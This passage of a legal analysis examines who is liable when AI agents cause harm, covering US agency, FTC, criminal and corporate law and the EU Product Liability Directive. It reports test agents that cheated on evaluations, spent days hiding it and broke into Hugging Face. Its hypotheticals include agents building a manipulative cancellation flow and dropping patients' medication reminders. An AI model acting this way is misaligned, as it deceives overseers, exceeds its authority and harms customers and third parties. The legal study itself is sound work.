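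This seldom frees the company from liability, since people are responsible for how they use their instruments, but it affects what a claimant has to prove. An employer is liable when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee perfectly. If a machine causes the injury, the claimant usually has to prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective.

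In a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of HR software, a 2024 ruling treated the company as a possible agent of the employers that had handed over part of their hiring to it. PYMNTS cites the case as a sign of how agency law might apply to AI, but it describes the court as accepting the theory that Workday's screening tool was the agent. The case suggests that a provider may share its customers' liability when its tool takes over a decision the law regulates, but it doesn't show that software can be an agent in law.

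Courts could go further and treat an AI agent like an employee. *Bushey* shows how far an employer's liability can reach. A Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn, and for no known reason turned some wheels on the dock wall that controlled the valves, flooding the dock. His act served no purpose of his employer's and nobody could have predicted it, but the court still held the government liable because damage by sailors returning from shore leave was a characteristic risk of running a ship.

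If the same rule applied to the clinic agents, the founders' care would no longer be a defence. They would be liable even if they had written "never make it harder to leave", read the plan and tested the release, provided that the agents had done something wrongful in the course of their work. Victims could therefore claim in cases where nobody was careless and they would otherwise have no one to claim from. The usual defence, that the worker was pursuing private business, would rarely succeed because an agent has none, although mining cryptocurrency on the company's servers might come close.

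One objection is that it isn't obvious who the employer would be. Businesses generally aren't liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, and the founders rent their agents from another company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI agent works under two sets of instructions, because the developer builds in limits before the user types anything. Courts have faced a similar problem with temporary workers, and they tend to ask who controlled the task that went wrong. That would usually be the founders, although they can't retrain the model.

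It is also unclear how to decide whether an agent acted wrongfully. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place. That test works for the cancellation page, but less well for an agent that reads ten thousand usage records in a minute, because no person has ever done that.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the FTC

Regulators took up these questions after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports how Chris Painter, president of METR, described it to senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The agents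 had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had already begun investigating AI companies earlier in the year (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). A senior official told Reuters that the break-in had made the matter more urgent, and that the agency would demand information and compel executives to testify (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but would say nothing more (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026).

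Five days earlier, at a Reuters event in Austin, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued that the people who direct AI agents are responsible for what the agents do. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. He said that audit trails, the records of what the agents were told and what they did, show that people instructed the agents and the agents obeyed.

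Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, gives a nearly opposite account, in which no human at OpenAI or any other leading developer directed or even suggested that its agents hack a victim. Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack, since that was the test, but there is no sign that anyone told them to hack Hugging Face. The hammer comparison fits the instruction but not the choice of target, because a hammer doesn't choose what it hits. It fits the clinic founders' case even less well, since their instruction didn't mention cancelling.

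Ferguson's view does help predict whom the FTC would pursue. In December 2025 the agency set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* explains that the agency followed Ferguson's earlier dissent, which objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might misuse it. The distinction between providing a tool and misusing it doesn't protect OpenAI, which both made and used the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the clinic case, it would tend to protect the tool provider but not the founders' company, which used the tool.

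The FTC could act against the founders' company without showing that anyone meant to trap clinics. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act also requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims about its Prime subscription, including that it had deliberately made cancelling hard. The FTC said the process took customers through four pages, the same number as in the process the agents built for clinics. Amazon's process was designed by people, some of whom called it "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

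The clinics are businesses, but that might not protect the founders. In 2022 the payment processor First American paid $4.9 million to settle FTC claims that it had trapped small businesses in costly contracts. The founders' knowledge would affect the penalty more than the finding of a violation. The FTC can seek refunds and an order to stop without proving knowledge, but to win civil penalties it must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances implied it knew. The manager couldn't bring this kind of case herself, because neither federal law lets customers sue.

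Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails amounts to a de facto federal standard for keeping detailed logs. A remark at an event is not a rule, but a company facing an investigation would prefer to have the logs. The founders' log would begin with "raise retention by 5%" and show no limit that protected customers, so it might help the FTC more than the founders.

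### Laws that require somebody to intend the act

Criminal law is harder to apply, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer *intentionally* without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, illustrated the problem in testimony to senators, which Johnson quotes. He said that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what happened at OpenAI, the result would read like an indictment containing a confession.

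Ohm's substitution works because a company has no mind, so American courts attribute to it the intentions of employees who act for it. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to get better marks on a test, prosecutors could have attributed their intent to OpenAI. When agents do it, there may be no human intent to attribute. Prosecutors would have to show that some person knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he wouldn't look to the hacking law, as it stands, for a charge.

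Lawyers have suggested two ways round this. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that after several such incidents AI companies can't say they didn't know their agents might do it again. Alston & Bird (2026) point to wilful blindness, a doctrine that counts people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. Both suggestions share a weakness, because knowing that some agent will probably hack somebody is different from knowing that this one is hacking Hugging Face. Wilful blindness also requires the person to have believed the fact was highly likely, which would be hard to prove of an engineer who left a test environment badly sealed. As of July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case that had decided the point.

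The hacking law is easier to apply when a company intended its agent to do what it did. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into people's Amazon accounts, although the account holders had asked it to. PYMNTS reports that the users' permission wasn't enough, because Amazon hadn't given its own. Perplexity had built the agent to log in, so its intent was clear. The order was preliminary, and the case had gone to an appeals court by June.

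A suit over the Hugging Face breach itself will be a harder test. Liu reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

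Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that existing law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. His warning, which *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays from Bloomberg, is persuasive about criminal liability but less so about compensation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Ohm's testimony that companies could still have to answer in civil courts under state tort law and the FTC's powers, and neither depends on intent the way criminal law does.

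The same problem would help the founders if the manager accused them of fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. A human product manager who designed the page to wear customers down might have had that intention, and the company would have been liable for it. Because agents designed the page, the manager accusing the founders would struggle to prove that anyone meant to deceive her.

### Proposals to do without intention

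In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Because AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which depend on conduct rather than anyone's state of mind. A court could treat an agent as having intended the foreseeable results of its acts, or require the people who design and use the agent to take reasonable care, or greater care where the risk is high.

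Under the first version, the clinic agents would count as having intended to keep clinics paying against their will, because four screens and a confirmation e-mail foreseeably have that effect. The manager's fraud claim would then no longer fail for lack of intent. That seems right when the result is a refund or damages. It is much harder to defend in criminal law, where a founder could go to prison for an intention that neither the founder nor the agent had. Legislatures do create offences that don't require intent, but these mostly carry modest penalties.

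Reasonable care is also hard to measure for agents. Suppose a human developer makes five changes a day and one in a hundred harms a customer, while an agent makes 200 changes a day and one in a thousand does. Each of the agent's changes is a tenth as likely to cause harm, but the agent harms a customer every five days on average, and the developer every twenty. A court that compared individual changes would find that the agent exceeded the standard of reasonable care, but a court that considered the company's whole output might not.

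A proposal from Harvard is modeled on liability for animals, which can also cause harm that nobody intended. Under traditional American law, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous, although many states have stricter rules for bites. Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents follows the same logic as the dog rule, since an owner who has seen the dog bite can't claim to be surprised when it bites again.

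The comparison gives courts a familiar way to hold someone liable for a creature that chooses its own actions, but it is less helpful in deciding which animal an agent resembles. The same model may be harmless when it drafts release notes and dangerous when it holds a powerful credential. An update can also change every copy of a model overnight, so last year's good behaviour is weaker evidence than it would be for a dog. The provider, which has seen the model misbehave in tests, may know more about how it tends to behave than the company keeping it. A keeper's strict liability also covers only harm from the trait that makes the animal dangerous. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if it mauls a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over it while it sleeps. The manager would have to persuade a court that designing a manipulative web page is the kind of danger agents are known for, and that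 a rule made for injuries should cover subscription charges.

Politicians have focused on hacking and on developers. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to Roll Call, a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers responsible for reckless design and users responsible for reckless deployment. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The European Union is about to do much the same for defective software.

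Ohm suggested holding developers and deployers strictly liable only when an agent's cyberattack causes serious injury or death, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also wants Congress to let victims of such attacks sue under the hacking law. Alston & Bird note that the law already allows some private suits, so the change would matter mainly if it also removed the need to prove that someone intended the break-in.

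*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would put more of the burden on users. A user who gives an agent a lawful goal would be strictly liable for a crime the agent commits in pursuing it, if the risk was common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing the agent's safeguards would be a separate offence. This would give founders a strong reason to keep up with what agents are known to do. But common knowledge can change within a few months, and a two-founder company is more likely than a large one to find out too late.

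## Liability without fault for defective software in the European Union

From 9 December 2026, a company whose defective software injures someone in the European Union must compensate them, even if it took every reasonable precaution or found out about the defect too late. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets this rule and replaces a law from 1985. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, but Article 4(1) now lists it as one, alongside electricity and raw materials.

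Under Article 10(1), a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. None of this depends on how the company behaved, so the founders' care is no defence, though it would matter in a negligence claim.

The directive covers products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. The original text put the start "after 9 December", but the old law covers only products from before the 9th, so neither would have applied to software released that day. The EU corrected the date in May. It is unclear when a product that changes every day becomes a new one. Under Article 17, a "substantial modification" starts a new ten-year period for claims, which suggests that a large enough update could bring older software under the new rules.

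### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it (Article 4(10)). The founders' company therefore counts as the manufacturer of its scheduling software even if agents wrote every line. This holds whether clinics install the software or use it online. According to slides by BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, the German draft law excludes only bare source code, which it treats as content, like an e-book.

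The definition also includes people who develop a product for their own use. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian consultant who builds tools with a coding agent, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that using software internally doesn't make someone a manufacturer. This is right for his example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, because she hasn't developed a product, but it is doubtful for a clinic whose AI agents build its own reminder system. Article 4(9) treats the first use of such a product in a business as putting it into service, so the clinic could be liable to its patients as a manufacturer.

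Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer, unless the original manufacturer authorised the change (Article 8(2)). Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A web agency that had its agents rebuild the scheduling software to rank emergency patients would probably count as a manufacturer.

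Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website would still be covered. Article 4(7) supports this reading because it includes commercial supply "free of charge". If the founders build a volunteer's code library into their product and the library fails, the volunteer is exempt, but the founders' company is liable for the library as part of its own product.

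### An update that drops medication reminders

Suppose the scheduling software also texts patients reminders to take their medicine. The agents, still trying to raise retention, rewrite the messaging system to send clinics a weekly report on missed appointments, and the new version no longer sends the medication reminders. The automated tests pass and the employee approves the update. In Munich, a man with epilepsy misses several doses, has a seizure and breaks his hip. His treatment and lost earnings come to €80,000.

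The directive covers personal injury and the financial losses that follow from it (Article 6). If a health insurer paid for the patient's treatment and has taken over that part of the claim, it can sue in the patient's place (Article 5(2)). The founders may therefore face claims from both the patient and the insurer.

Software is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7(1)). A court considers, among other things, how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so. The reminders fit that description better than the scheduling software as a whole does.

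The company could argue that the reminder texts were a convenience and that patients remain responsible for taking their own medicine. This argument would be fair if the company had told patients that the texts were ending, but weak if it had advertised that patients would never miss a dose. It matters little whether the agents dropped the texts by mistake or decided they weren't worth sending, because a design can be defective even when the software does exactly what its designer intended. Checking for coding faults therefore gives the company limited protection.

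### Control after the sale

The maker of a kettle can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably wasn't there when the kettle went on sale. Article 11(2) rules out this defence when the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. In those cases, the founders couldn't escape liability by showing that the reminders worked when the clinic signed up.

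Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies an update, authorises someone else to supply one, or is able to supply one. A company that hosts its own software therefore keeps control as long as the service runs. The founders' standing permission for the agents to release changes doesn't remove that control. An update from the company's agents is most naturally the company's own, and even if a court treated it as someone else's, the company would still have authorised it.

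A product that learns can become unsafe without any update. Suppose the reminder system learns from patients' behaviour and stops texting people who ignore it. After six months, it no longer texts the most forgetful patients, who need reminders most. Under Article 7(2), courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features, and judge the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control instead of when it was sold. The founders can't defend themselves by proving that the system was safe at launch. The manufacturer has to pay whether or not anyone is to blame, even though Matthias thought that nobody would be responsible for what such machines do.

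If the founders repair the system, the improved version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective (Article 7(3)).

### What the patient has to prove

The patient doesn't know what the agents changed, but the company does. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate (Article 9). That would probably include the agents' logs. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so it couldn't just hand over ten thousand pages of raw logs. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, warns that disclosure may reach messages to a company's in-house lawyers, which many EU countries don't treat as privileged.

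If the company doesn't disclose the evidence it must, the court presumes that the product was defective (Article 10(2)). A company that never kept logs may avoid this presumption, since the duty covers only evidence it has. But it would then have little evidence to rebut the other presumptions.

A court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Reminders that stopped because of a bug would probably count as a malfunction. If the agents removed the reminders on purpose, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, and the patient would have to prove the defect in another way.

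He also gets help with causation. If he establishes the defect and his injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury (Article 10(3)). A seizure is a typical result of missing epilepsy medicine. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*, and the court must then presume it (Article 10(4)). This second rule could matter a great deal for software that agents wrote and nobody at the company fully understands.

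The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show from its records that the patient had switched off the texts a month before the update.

### Defences that remain

| What the company might argue | Article | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents decided this and nobody at the company knew | None | No, because the claim doesn't depend on fault |
| The reminders worked when the clinic bought the software | 11(1)(c) | No, because the company controlled the update |
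| The law required the change | 11(1)(d) | No, because no law did |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | 11(1)(e) | Very unlikely; a test with one patient account would have revealed it |
| The clinic should have noticed and phoned the patient | 13(1) | No, because a third party's failure doesn't reduce what the patient can claim |
| The patient ignored a warning that the texts had stopped | 13(2) | Perhaps, for some or all of the claim |

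The fourth argument is the "development risk" defence. It depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so the founders' ignorance is irrelevant. The agents' unpredictability doesn't help much, because even if nobody could have predicted what the agents would write, the company would have to prove that nobody could have found the defect in the finished update. The defence is more promising for a model that fails in a way no known test would detect.

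The company can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes the patient (Article 15), and the directive makes no exception for small companies. The patient has three years to sue, counted from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. His right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

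### When several companies are liable

Suppose the reminders had stopped because of a bug in a text-message component that the founders bought from another company. Both companies would be liable, and the patient could collect the full €80,000 from either (Articles 8 and 12(1)). If he chose the founders' company, it could then try to recover some of the money from the component's maker under national law (Article 14).

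The company may have waived its right to recover from the component's maker. Under Article 12(2), a company that builds software into its product can't recover from the maker of a defective software component if their contract waives that right and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when the component went on sale. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked companies. If a court would otherwise have assigned 60% of the €80,000 loss to the component's maker, the waiver would cost the founders €48,000.

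The rule can also help the founders. Their company is tiny, so if it sells its booking component to a large hospital-software firm, it can ask for the same waiver, which would protect it from claims by the firm but not from claims by patients. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues at the law firm Covington (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the German and Slovak drafts leave out Article 12(2). The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

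The company that supplied the agent tool is harder to hold liable. A component has to be part of the product or connected to it (Article 4(4)), and a coding agent that writes an update but doesn't help run it is more like a machine in the factory. The tool provider would more clearly be a component maker if the live software used its model, for example to write the texts. Even then, it could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the founders' design of the product. The patient might instead argue that the coding agent is itself a defective product, but courts haven't yet had to decide what safety people can expect from one.

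If the founders' company is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the software's importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that this wider choice of defendants should make it easier to claim when the manufacturer is abroad.

### Two months of subscription charges

The manager whose clinic kept paying for two months after it closed can't claim compensation under the directive. Article 6(1) limits compensation to death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the product itself; and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is money lost without any of these kinds of damage.

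The manager's claim would fail for other reasons too. Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, and the company charged a clinic. A defect also has to make the product less safe, and the cancellation page was unfair but not dangerous. The epileptic patient can recover lost wages because they result from his injury, but the manager cannot recover the subscription fee, even though it is also a financial loss. She can still bring her contract claim and any other claim national law allows, because the directive does not affect them (Article 2(4)).

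The exclusion for business losses covers much more than subscriptions. The directive covers property unless people use it *only* for work, but excludes data that they use professionally. The rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database therefore couldn't have claimed under it, but a family whose photographs an agent deleted from an online album could. Januschewsky notes that the directive also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage, so people can claim for small losses too.

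These limits are defensible, because a company that had to compensate every business for every loss from a software fault could owe far more than it ever earned. But under them, the founders have a strong financial reason to test the reminders and no additional reason to look at the cancellation page.

### National laws at the deadline

A directive requires governments to put it into their own law. By Reed Smith's count in about August 2026, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany followed when its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament by 4 December.

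If Austria misses the deadline, a patient in Vienna can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Januschewsky advises software makers to act as if the new rules already applied, because national parliaments can change little in them.

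Article 3 forbids countries to make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it. The directive clearly permits some differences, such as Finland's decision not to offer the development risk defence, but it may not permit others. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped "excessive" from the "excessive difficulties" that a claimant must face under Article 10(4). A patient could then benefit from the presumption more easily in Helsinki than in Munich, at least until a court decides whether the change is lawful.

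### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have worked alongside each country's negligence rules. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Such claims now depend on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

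Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He predicted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* that a patchwork of 27 legal systems would suffocate European start-ups. A July 2025 study for Parliament found both directives inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended a separate regime of liability without fault, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

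Parliament took up the argument again on 22 October 2026, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, asked for the directive to be brought back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. She argued that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

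Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. She also argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues.

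Van Sparrentak's charger example supports the Product Liability Directive, which already treats software the same way as chargers, better than it supports the withdrawn proposal, which would still have required proof of fault. Her point about testing is stronger, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the new rules if it never put the product on the market or into service (Article 11(1)(a)), so the rules may not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under the directive anyway because it is a company.

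The AI Act is extensive, as Kokalari says, but it doesn't serve the same purpose as the directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, has argued that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. Kokalari's worry about costs is more serious for small firms, although 27 sets of national rules are costly for them too. If the Commission proposed the directive again, it would still need the agreement of the governments that resisted it the first time.

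## What founders and directors bear personally, and what insurance covers

A company that owes compensation pays it from its own assets, and the founders don't normally have to add theirs. If an injured patient wins $1 million from the scheduling company and it has only $200,000, the founders lose the company but keep their houses, and the patient doesn't get the other $800,000. This rule, called limited liability, lets people start risky businesses and buy shares without checking every decision.

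### What incorporation doesn't protect

Limited liability protects founders as owners, but it doesn't protect them from the consequences of what they do themselves. If a founder tells the clinic manager that her subscription has ended, knowing that it hasn't, the manager can sue the founder as well as the company.

Agents may make it easier to hold founders personally liable. A founder usually has only a remote part in a harmful update written by an employee, but if agents write it, typing "raise retention by 5%" may be the last thing any person did before a patient's medication reminders stopped. The patient could argue that whoever typed the instruction was personally careless. Courts generally hold managers liable only for wrongs they took part in, so a co-founder who had no part in the instruction would have a better defence.

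Founders also give up some of their protection when they personally guarantee the company's debts, which banks and landlords often ask the owners of small companies to do. If the agents' discounts cut the company's income so much that it misses a loan payment, the bank can collect from the founder who guaranteed the loan, regardless of who chose the discounts.

Some statutes make individuals personally liable. In the United States, people who control a company's finances can themselves owe payroll tax that the company withheld from staff but never passed on to the government, if the failure was wilful, which can include recklessness. A founder who lets an agent decide which bills to pay first should make sure the agent can't delay paying this tax.

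Statements to investors are another risk, because American securities law forbids misleading buyers of shares even in a private company. A founder who knows about the cancellation page and tells investors that retention rose because clinics love the product may be personally liable for fraud. If the founder only repeated an agent's favorable summary, the investors would have to show that the founder knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* points out that the same board records can help or hurt a company's defense in such a suit. A record that the founder had opened the manager's complaint a week before the pitch would be strong evidence that the founder knew.

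Courts can also hold owners liable for the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They do this rarely, mostly when owners have treated the company's money as their own or used the company as a front for fraud. They don't usually do it just because the company can't pay a claim.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Founders who sit on the board also owe duties to the company. Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, so its law matters most here. The company can enforce these duties, as can shareholders on its behalf, or creditors if it becomes insolvent, but the clinic manager normally can't. While the two founders own all the shares, nobody is likely to sue them, but that changes once they take on investors or run out of money.

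The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, and won't second-guess a decision just because it turned out badly. To prove a breach of this duty, a shareholder has to show gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement.

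A founder who adopts an agent's strategy without reading it looks quite similar to the directors in *Van Gorkom*. But after that case, Delaware let companies add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes such clauses as routine, so a careless founder may breach the duty without owing damages.

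The clause doesn't cover disloyalty, so shareholders try to bring oversight claims, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors can be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that the duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), an ice-cream maker's contaminated products had killed three people, and its board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The court let the claim proceed because a board has to oversee the risks most critical to the business.

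These claims still seldom succeed. The judge in *Caremark* called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026). In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the panel that blew out of a 737 in flight in January 2024. Workers had removed the panel's bolts for a repair and not put them back. The shareholders listed dozens of warnings in reports to the board, but the court took those reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026).

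One of the warnings resembles the clinic employee's approvals. Boeing had trouble with "stamping", the way workers certify finished jobs, and the board learned that it had not improved between 2021 and 2023. The Delaware court treated this as an ongoing risk that managers were working on, rather than a red flag. Directors who know that sign-offs are unreliable and keep trying to fix them are therefore fairly safe from personal liability.

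The clinic founders have no such reports, and nobody tells them what the agents have changed. This helps a shareholder argue that they never set up a system. But the shareholder would still have to prove bad faith, and two busy founders who didn't think to set one up were probably just careless. Their position gets worse after the manager complains. Directors may take business risks, but, as Larkin and colleagues note, they have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. A founder who concludes that the page is illegal and keeps it because retention is up can't rely on the business judgment rule.

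Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on their staff, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this protection covers informed reliance on AI but not blind reliance. Even informed reliance may not be covered, because the statute's protection for expert advice refers to a "person", which an AI agent isn't. A founder might instead treat the agent's report as a company record, which directors may also rely on, but a court could easily decide that a plan is not a record.

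According to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026. It is therefore unclear how much a board must check when agents make the decisions.

### A chief executive who took a chatbot's advice

The closest case so far is a contract dispute. In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if sales were high enough, and agreed that the studio's two founders and its chief executive would keep operational control and could be fired only for cause. In 2025, Krafton forecast that the sequel would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the deal made him look like a "pushover".

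A colleague warned Kim that firing the three for cause probably wouldn't cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the payment would be hard to cancel. He kept asking, and ChatGPT produced a strategy in case negotiations failed, which included taking control of the studio's access to the online store where it would sell the game. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month and then fired all three. She held that Krafton had broken the contract, gave the studio's chief executive his job back and extended the period for earning the payment. She left any damages for a later stage.

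Kim wasn't a defendant, so the ruling doesn't decide whether he breached a duty to Krafton. He knew what he wanted when he adopted the strategy, and both a colleague and the chatbot had told him it would be difficult. The clinic founders never saw their agents' plan, so they knew less than Kim did, but they also acted less deliberately.

The case shows how much evidence such a strategy can leave behind. Kim had shared the chatbot's plan with a colleague, so the court could compare it step by step with what Krafton did. He admitted at trial to deleting some of his relevant ChatGPT logs, which is unlikely to have helped him.

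### The Amazon executives

Regulators don't have to prove a breach of duty to the company. When the FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over how people joined and left Prime, it also named three executives. The test for personal liability appears in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), a ruling from a few days before the trial. The FTC must show that a person

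1. took part directly in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it, and
2. knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to it, or suspected it strongly and avoided finding out.

It doesn't have to show that the person meant to defraud anyone.

Judge John Chun held that two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, met this test for any violation the FTC proved against Amazon. Both had run Prime and had received reports that customers were joining without realising it. Chun had already found that Amazon committed one violation by taking people's billing details before disclosing all the terms. He left the liability of the third executive, Russell Grandinetti, to the jury. Grandinetti oversaw about 30,000 people, and Prime began reporting to him directly only in 2021.

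Lindsay and Ghani argued that control over Prime was spread across many teams. Chun replied that the FTC didn't have to show that anyone had sole control. He also rejected the argument that others had set up the process before Lindsay and Ghani took over. Founders who say that the agents designed the page would be making much the same arguments, which would probably be rejected too.

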